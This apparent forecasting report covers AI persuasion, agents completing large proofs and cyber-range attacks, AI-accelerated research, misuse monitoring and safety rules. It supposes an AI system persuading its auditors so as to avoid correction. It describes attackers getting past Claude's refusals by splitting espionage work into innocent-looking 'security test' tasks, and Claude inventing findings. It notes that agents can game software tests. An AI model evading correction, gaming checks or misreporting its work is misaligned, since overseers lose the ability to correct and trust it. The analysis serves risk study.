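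One reply to the argument from attention is that somebody who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening has already given it their attention. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early forecast, noted that persuasion depends on how much time people spend with the persuader, and predicted that they would spend that time with AI companions. Users may also care what a companion thinks, unlike participants in these experiments, whose persuaders were strangers. The eight-week study is only weak evidence against this reply, because its participants used the chatbot as an assistant and had known it for only a month.

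People might also start asking an assistant they trust for political advice, and then the assistant wouldn't need to find a chance to bring up politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At that rate, somebody with ten conversations a week would average about 0.4 conversations on elections or voting in eight weeks. That number could grow quickly if more people come to rely on assistants, and it would be worth measuring before every election.

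Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to run accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the accounts were more successful than about 98% of human users, whereas the model had beaten only about 78% in an earlier OpenAI test, in which paid raters judged similar arguments. One reason may be that the accounts freely used false identities, including that of a rape victim. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too.

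The Reddit result fits the argument from attention better than it first seems to, because everyone on that forum had asked for a debate and the accounts could easily start one. A swarm of artificial personas would have to take part in ordinary conversations for months to get this kind of attention.

### How far a campaign could move a population

A forecaster can combine persuasiveness and attention in a simple formula:

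population shift = share of people who engage × average shift × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose that 5% of voters have a proper conversation with a campaign's AI, that it moves their opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that half of this shift lasts until election day. The average opinion of the electorate then moves by 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 points. An experiment on the same AI would find a shift of 10 points, which is forty times as large.

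Half is a reasonable guess for a campaign in the last few weeks before a vote. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, only 14% of the AI's effect remained, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They could also no longer detect the AI's effect on donations after four and a half months.

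| Case | Share who engage | Shift | Share that lasts | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 10 points | 50% | 0.25 points |
| The same campaign, many months before the vote | 5% | 10 points | 14% | 0.07 points |
| Texting, if 1.7% reply and 15% of those keep talking | 0.26% | 10 points | 50% | 0.01 points |
| An assistant that argues with 40% of voters | 40% | 10 points | 50% | 2 points |

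The last row is hypothetical, but it shows that a forecaster should watch the share of people who engage with the models, which could still grow eightfold or more. Models already move the people they talk to by more than 10 points, and doubling that effect would at most double the population shift.

"Engage" has to mean a sustained conversation. In the eight-week study, about 60% of the group had at least one conversation in which the policy came up. If we count all of them as engaged and assume that half of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations lasts, the predicted shift is about 0.11 standard deviations, more than three times the actual shift.

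Most people who become slightly less opposed to something still vote against it, so a shift of 0.25 points in average agreement isn't the same as 0.25% of the vote. For a little-known ballot proposal, the 21 percentage points that Velez and colleagues found are a better starting point. If 5% of voters had such a conversation and half the effect lasted, support would rise by about half a percentage point and the gap between the two sides would change by about one, which could decide a very close vote. The effect on a presidential election would probably be smaller, because people have firmer opinions about the candidates and both parties can use the same tools.

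Effects of this size are also very hard to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experimenter would need more than 200,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.25 points. The polls in key races in 2026 were off by about four points. Tadepalli is right that nothing dramatic has happened, but we can't tell from election results whether AI conversations moved opinion by a quarter of a point or not at all.

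### What became of the prediction

Altman was right about the capability, at least for written conversations of a few minutes between strangers. By June 2026, AI could out-persuade world champions who had prepared for weeks. It had not surpassed top experts at virtually everything, so the order he predicted also held. Whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" that is still open. If AI surpasses experts that broadly before 2028, as some of the forecasters in the previous section consider quite possible, the gap will have been less than two years.

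He would be wrong if he meant persuasion in a broader sense, such as Linch's, which includes building relationships, setting the agenda and inventing new ideologies. Linch puts current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional. That is a personal judgement, and it relies heavily on how little influence these systems visibly have. But it's fair to ask for more than quick, well-informed written arguments before calling a system superhuman at persuasion in general.

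The strange outcomes have mostly not occurred, at least in elections. The post was about what AI would be able to do, and anyone who read it in 2023 as a warning that AI would soon control public opinion also had to assume that people would use AI in that way. They could have noticed this assumption at the time by asking why a voter would spend fifteen minutes arguing with a machine. The 2025 experimenters themselves warned that people might not choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a study.

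For catastrophic risk, the average opinion of a population may be the wrong thing to measure. A plot to seize power might need the cooperation of only a few officers, and an AI system acting to avoid correction might need to convince only the people who check its work. The system would already have their attention, because listening to it is part of their job. They may talk to it every day for months, and one mistaken approval could be enough to let it avoid correction.

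The experiments above provide little evidence about whether a model could persuade an officer or a safety auditor, because their participants had little at stake. Officers and auditors have training, colleagues to consult and a great deal to lose. A more relevant test would have one group of auditors work on realistic cases for several weeks with a model that had secret instructions to get one unsafe system approved. A second group would work with a human colleague who had the same instructions. The experimenters could count how many auditors in each group approved the unsafe system.

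## Testing predictions about the automation of whole projects

Forecasters who predicted that AI would automate whole projects had fewer human obstacles to consider than those who predicted mass persuasion, because agents can write a proof or a computer program without an audience, while a political campaign needs voters who are willing to listen. In 2026, agents finished some very large projects much sooner than specialists had expected, mostly in fields where a computer can check the result.

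A project here means work that would take a person or team months or years. Agents have automated a project if they do nearly all of the work while people choose the goal and give occasional directions. One early case was the compiler that helped persuade Cotra to give up a cautious forecast. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote it from scratch in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the core of the Linux operating system, a demanding test that anyone can repeat.

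### Two very long proofs

In their proofs, mathematicians leave out steps that other mathematicians will find obvious. Before a computer can check a proof, somebody has to write out every step in the language of a program such as Lean. Mathematicians call this formalising the proof, and it can take far longer than writing the original.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to formalise it. The effort had a five-year grant, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems.

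The agents failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had built for people and agents to share such work. Prove2Me keeps a map of how the theorems depend on one another, which DAPLab (2026) calls a "simple but key idea". Agents used the map to decide what to prove next, so many of them could work at once without each having to remember the whole project. The platform also keeps a plain-language description of every theorem, which helped agents find and reuse one another's results.

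During the run, people gave the agents little mathematical help. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, sometimes told them which theorem to prioritise. But people had already supplied the platform, a large library of formal mathematics, and a simplified version of Wiles's proof, which the agents followed. The project is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out an enormous plan than that they can devise one. Buzzard praised the achievement but told The Next Web that it reveals nothing new about mathematics.

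The next, larger project was to formalise the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Finite groups are mathematical structures that describe symmetry, and the classification lists all their basic building blocks. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that formalised the proof in 24 days.

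People did more in this case. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors and reproduce the plan they gave the agents at the start. If all 31 had worked on all 24 days, they would have done 744 days of work, or about three working years. This estimate is probably too high for the run itself, but it leaves out any preparation. The agents' task also involved more than translating the published proof, which had 34 noteworthy problems that somebody had to resolve. The most serious required proving one of the main theorems in a different way.

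Forecasts based on time horizons would not have predicted either result. In November 2026, the best agents' 50% time horizon was still only about a working week. Cotra had suggested in March that agents might get around this limit by dividing up large projects, and mathematics turned out to be unusually easy to divide. Formalising mathematics may soon be cheap as well. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three ordinary Claude subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days.

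### A network with no planted weakness

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute uses such ranges to measure how dangerous models are, and its forecasts have repeatedly underestimated how fast models would improve. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of the security tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models soon exceeded that trend too.

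In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It then spent five months working with a security firm to build a harder simulation, or range, called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

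The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
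| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs but may sometimes fail, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about one time in twenty. Still, the change from the older model is far too large to be luck. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

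The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. In a real company, defenders would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the intruder and shut it out. However, Zero Energy follows many recommended practices that real companies neglect.

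Real products can also be harder to attack than a simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none in the "Elite" category above. The range result shows that models can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably secure but unwatched network. It doesn't show how often criminals will do this, which depends partly on whether they can get a model this strong without its safeguards.

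### Research inside an AI company

The automation of AI research is harder to assess because no single result would mark it as complete. In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra that month, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model was the intern he had wanted, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI therefore met the goal by its own judgement, but nobody outside the company had agreed on a test for it.

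A better question is how much AI speeds up progress at the companies that build it. Many forecasters expected a small effect. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun when he wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring.

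There were good reasons for low forecasts. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Programming is only part of a researcher's job, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. If programming takes up half of someone's time, even instant programming can't make that person more than twice as productive.

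The amount of code a company writes is a poor guide for the same reason. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold by the summer, and METR (2026) showed in July that this increase had two very different possible explanations. Writing code might have become at least 23 times faster, with most of the extra code adding little because other work held up the research. Or writing code might have sped up much less, with each extra piece of code being more useful.

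Staff from METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their assessment, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The AI Futures Project used this estimate when it shortened its forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

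METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its guess that AI caused about 80% of it is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of its four measures of capabilities, when developers started training models to reason step by step. AI assistants probably had little to do with that one, so a faster trend alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

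METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment for the work and was free to state its main conclusions, so those conclusions are more credible than the company's own claims. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see.

A comparison with Anthropic's own account suggests that the redactions did not hide a much slower pace. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

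Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" could include work in which a person made the most important decision. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

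Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of this trend in which Claude leads most of the research by the middle of 2027 and nearly all of it by the end of that year, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share starts from 1% in February and follows an S-shaped curve, it reaches 90% around the following February. If it grows by the same number of percentage points each month through the same two points, it reaches 90% around the end of 2027. The last tenth may also be the hardest to automate, and research can't move faster than the parts that still need people.

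### Why faster AI research changes every other forecast

Most new uses of language models affect one activity, but automated AI research can make all the other uses arrive sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months.

Even a much smaller acceleration can make a plan too slow. Suppose that at the old pace, models would be able to guide a novice through a biological attack in three years, and that a system for screening orders of genetic material takes two years to build. The system would be ready a year early. If AI progress were twice as fast, models would gain this ability after 18 months, six months before the system was ready.

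| Speed of AI progress | Dangerous ability arrives after | Defence is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 36 months | 12 months early |
| 1.3 times | 28 months | 4 months early |
| 2 times | 18 months | 6 months late |
| 3 times | 12 months | 12 months late |

The defence could arrive in time or a year late, depending on where the speed-up falls within METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI could also speed up parts of the defence, such as the software, but probably not the passage of a law or an international agreement.

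The pace may also keep rising, because better models can do more of the research on their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But the extrapolation is fragile, because it assumes that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to everything else that research needs.

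A faster pace is not dangerous in itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But waiting for full automation before worrying is a mistake. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it objected that the company's argument did not account for a large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR found such an acceleration, slightly ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027".

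### The argument that adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against such alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may become as important as electricity but expect this to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will have to make similar changes for AI, and that rules and liability will slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They think rapid progress in models is weak evidence of how quickly the world will change.

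Evidence from 2026 mostly supports these predictions for the economy as a whole. A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that white-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment grew by 4.4 million. Employers mostly stopped hiring instead of laying people off, and the report names AI as a possible cause. But in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and no agent could do a day of office work, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

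Individual workers report much bigger gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent said that AI made work about three times as fast but increased its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR suspects that even these figures may be too high. People are poor judges of these gains, as METR found when experienced programmers in one of its trials took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. By February 2026, newer tools seemed to speed programmers up, but METR (2026) no longer considered the trial reliable, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and this made a fair comparison difficult. Their unwillingness is also a sign of how quickly they had adopted it.

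The argument is much weaker for the projects described above, because none of them needed the rest of the economy to adopt anything. A proof doesn't need customers, an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training. METR's results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about AI's effects on society, and METR is unsure how far gains on benchmarks carry over to real work. But for catastrophic risk, the average speed of adoption matters less than the speed of a few companies and criminals, because slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, doesn't protect against an attacker who adopts AI within a week.

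### Which projects should come next

Agents succeeded where an automatic check could quickly show whether a step had worked. If the agents had written the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without a checker, and each of its 29,500 intermediate theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole proof would have had only about a 5% chance of being correct. Because Lean checked each proof, the agents could have failed on nine out of ten attempts at every theorem and still finished after about 295,000 attempts, as long as they were able to prove each one.

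An agent must also be able to fail and try again without losing much. Zero Energy had no defenders, so a model that made a mistake could try something else. On a network with an alert security team, one mistake could end the attack. The range therefore tested the conditions that suit agents best. In AI research, a program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, but a large training run can take weeks and use computing power that the company wanted for something else. This difference would explain why METR found the clearest gains on well-specified tasks.

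A forecaster can use these features to estimate the order in which agents will take over other projects. The dates in this table are rough judgements.

| Project | How people can check it | How soon a mistake shows | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising published mathematics | Proof checker | Minutes | Already happening |
| Rewriting an old program in a newer language | Compare what the two programs do | Minutes | Common by the end of 2027 |
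| Making AI training code more efficient | Measure speed and loss | Minutes to days | Common at AI companies by the end of 2027 |
| Developing a new drug | Laboratory and clinical tests | Weeks to years | Agents design, people test |
| Running a firm without staff | Customers and profits | Months | Rare before 2029 |
| Reforming a school system | Pupils' later results | Years | People stay in charge |

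The top row is already well supported. On 4 November, nine days after announcing the classification, the same company released a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, described in Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. If agents are not routinely rewriting large programs by the end of 2027, either checkable results matter less than assumed here or adoption is slower, even among software companies.

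Automation can also lag on only some parts of a project. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that its definitions are convenient for the next person who needs them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Work that passes its checks but is hard to use will be a worse problem in fields with weaker checks. An agent that has to pass a set of software tests may write a program that passes them and is otherwise useless. Models still do poorly where the only check is an expert's judgement, as with the test designs that Kinniment and colleagues asked for.

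Automated attacks on computer networks should come much sooner than automated biological attacks, because laboratory work is slow, uses up materials and still needs skilled hands. Network attacks should come soonest against the many organisations that have nobody monitoring their systems at night. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and they can test a repair quickly, but they have to install it on every network, while an attacker needs to find only one without it.

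The imbalance within AI research may be the most serious. Researchers can measure whether a change made a model more capable from its loss or test scores. They have no equally good measure of whether a model would still behave well once it was more capable than the people checking it, and a mistake might not show until the model was in use. Unless researchers find better checks, agents will probably speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

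## Watching for first signs and deciding when to act

Forecasters will miss some uses and get the dates of others wrong. Even the AI Security Institute, which measures models' abilities, expected its hardest simulated network to withstand attack much longer than it did in December 2026. Somebody therefore has to watch what people do with models and decide in advance which signs should lead to action.

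### What each kind of monitoring can see

A company that runs a model on its own computers sees the most of how people use it, because every request passes through those computers. Its threat-intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts and publishes some of the cases. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules. It concluded from these accounts that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that how users coordinate AI agents is a better sign of danger.

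Such records leave out everyone the company failed to catch and everyone who used a different model. The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it picked the most notable and novel ones. These cases are good evidence that a use exists, but not of how common it is.

Investigators mostly look for harms they already recognise. To find uses that nobody has thought of, a company has to examine ordinary conversations, which are private. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in December 2024 to address this problem. A model summarised each conversation without identifying details, software grouped similar summaries, and a model then named each group. Analysts saw only groups above a minimum size. Because they didn't start from a list of topics, they found unexpected uses such as dream interpretation as well as expected ones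 such as programming. They also found a network of accounts writing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless by itself.

Anthropic later used the same method for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people give to Claude, and in 2025 OpenAI studied ChatGPT conversations with automated classifiers. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare uses, so these systems are better at detecting a new popular use than a new catastrophic one. For example, if a group needs 50 users to appear, five people planning a biological attack won't show up.

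Incident databases cover all developers, but they depend on somebody noticing an incident and reporting it. The public AI Incident Database, for example, collects press articles and files them under the incident they describe. Ten articles about one incident may all rely on a single company's announcement, and so count as one piece of evidence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, and 70% to 91% of them, depending on the risk, considered incident reporting and the sharing of security information effective. They rated no other measure higher. However, only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, and the survey collected opinions about measures that few people had tried.

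Horizon scanning means searching papers, software repositories, forums and markets for hints of something new. It can reveal uses that don't appear in any company's records. For example, if someone offered to name the owner of any anonymous forum account for $5, that would be a sign that people had begun to identify accounts in bulk. But most hints lead nowhere, and following them up takes time that busy officials don't have. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a set of rules for advanced models, complained in July 2025 that scanning the frontier of AI was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office. They asked for a special foresight unit.

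Early-warning tests can alert a developer to danger before anyone outside the company has the model. Testers choose tasks that are cheap to run and that a model should manage somewhat before it becomes dangerous, then repeat them during training. For biological attacks, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting could serve as an early warning. If a model passed, the developer would start a slower and more expensive trial with human beginners. Like the methods for predicting sudden jumps, these tests work only for abilities that someone has already identified.

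### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days, its investigators uncovered a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They had high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. The attackers had broken into a handful of their targets. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified victims and authorities, and published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November.

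Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. They had told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests, and each task looked innocent on its own. According to Anthropic's full report, the sustained activity eventually exposed the group. A monitor that judged one request at a time could have missed the whole campaign.

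In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were unlikely before 2025. In May 2025, four months before the discovery, the NCSC wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that it expected skilled people to stay involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so even a fully automated attack would not have been very surprising.

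The NCSC's forecast was correct as worded, since people still approved the important steps. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean there was little to worry about before 2027. An attacker who needs people for only a tenth of the work can run far more attacks with the same staff. It would have been more useful to forecast when AI would do most of the work in a successful intrusion.

Anthropic had better warning, because its tests had shown models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and in June 2025 it had identified an attacker who used Claude but still directed the work throughout. The company expected these capabilities to keep growing, but it was struck by how quickly attackers used them on a large scale.

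Many security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of a security company, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The hackers used well-known tools that defenders could already detect, and most of their attacks failed, so they might have done better with more human involvement. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

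The computer security researcher Toby Murray raised a different problem in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025). Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Outsiders therefore could not use the report to protect themselves, nor could they verify it. Within a day, Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

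These were good reasons to doubt the figure of 80% to 90%, which nobody outside the company could check, but weaker reasons to ignore the case. A first sign only has to show that people have begun to try something and that it sometimes works, and a low success rate matters less when attempts take little effort. Murray himself concluded that defenders would be foolish to assume that AI-enabled hacking would stay as poor as critics thought it was.

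By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This time its report included indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage case. The evidence still comes from one company that sees only its own users, but it is what one would expect if the original warning was right. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so anyone watching only the newest models would have missed nearly all of it.

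The public learned of the 2025 campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. If capabilities were still doubling every six months, they grew by about a quarter in that time. Such a delay is reasonable for a careful investigation, but a government that relies on published reports should allow for it.

### How often an alarm is real

Most things that look like first signs turn out to be harmless. Suppose that 2% of the signals reaching a monitor are real, and that the monitor catches 80% of these but also raises an alarm for 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 signals, 20 are real and produce 16 alarms. The other 980 produce 98 false alarms. So 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, are real.

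| Change to the monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| It catches every real signal | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| It has 1% false alarms instead of 10% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| A second, equally good monitor must confirm each alarm | 13 | 10 | 57% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few real signals. The second monitor helps almost as much, but the two together miss seven of the 20 real signals, while the first alone misses four. The calculation assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes. If both use the same language model, the second will probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

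Whether to act on a 14% chance of harm depends on the action. An action that would fully prevent the harm is worthwhile on average if the harm would be more than about seven times as great as the burden of acting. Having an investigator spend an hour on an account's records easily meets this standard. Withdrawing a model from millions of users usually doesn't, so a company needs a series of responses, from closer inspection to suspending an account and calling the police, with more evidence required at each stage.

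Catastrophic uses are harder to monitor for because they are rare. If only one signal in 100,000 were real, the same monitor would raise about 12,500 false alarms for every real signal it caught. No team could investigate them all properly, so monitoring can't be the main defence against a biological attack.

### Turning a threat model into a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must take a specified action. Analysts set one by linking the bottleneck in a threat model to a test score and writing down what must happen when a model reaches it.

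Suppose the bottleneck is laboratory work, and a model counts as dangerous if beginners using it complete a set of harmless procedures as often as trained technicians do. A trial of this takes months, so between trials the developer relies on a written test and estimates that a score of 60% corresponds to the dangerous level. The required action might be to keep the weights private and release the model only with safeguards that outside experts have tried and failed to break.

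If the developer waited for a score of 60%, it would act too late. Outsiders may get more out of the model than the testers did, the test has some error, and models improve while the developer prepares its safeguards. A margin can cover each of these:

action level = dangerous level − elicitation gap − test error − monthly rise × (months between tests + months to prepare)

With an elicitation gap of 10 points, a test error of 5, a rise of 2.5 points a month, four months between tests and two months to prepare, the action level is 60 − 10 − 5 − 2.5 × 6, or 30%. If progress were twice as fast, the action level would fall to 15%. At three times the speed it would fall to zero, and the safeguards would have to be ready already. (Real scores rarely rise in a straight line, so a developer should use its own forecast for the last term.)

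A large margin has a drawback, because safeguards also hinder honest biologists. The 60% is the least certain number, since a written test may be a poor predictor of lab work. A low score is fairly good evidence of safety, but a high score is mainly a reason to run a trial with beginners urgently. The developer should keep the safeguards in place until the trial's results arrive.

### What the rules asked of developers in December 2026

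The European Union has the more detailed rules on forecasting. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to begin enforcing them a year later.

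The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that could affect society as a whole by reviewing incidents, near misses and information from users and outside researchers. Their tests must include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected abilities.

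For each of the four main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. In August 2025, METR published a sample safety framework, drawn mainly from the Code, with a section for these estimates (METR, 2025).

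The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before going ahead. The European Commission has therefore made forecasts a possible reason for action as well as a documentation requirement. But developers still choose their own tiers and dates. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so the office could compare each company's past estimates with what happened and demand wider margins from companies whose estimated dates were too late.

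Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, an external auditor should assess them independently, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved.

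The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim to hold the board committees' first reviews by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

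President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. The commitments, as these reports describe them, concern what models can do now and include no forecast of when models will become more dangerous. An auditor could therefore find every control working in January and not warn that the controls would be inadequate by June.

### Acting on a forecast or waiting for evidence

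People who prefer to wait for evidence can point to a long list of dangers that didn't arrive as predicted. A government that acted on the most vivid scenario in the 2018 report on malicious AI, for example, would have prepared for cleaning robots carrying bombs. Evidence also shows what to defend against. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic could adapt its detectors to a pattern of attack it had seen. A rule based on a mistaken forecast might keep a useful tool from doctors for years, and rules are hard to repeal once officials and companies have built their work around them. The companies that know most about future models also have a commercial interest in what governments believe about them. With good monitoring, those who wait for evidence can still respond quickly. Anthropic needed only days to start banning the spies' accounts.

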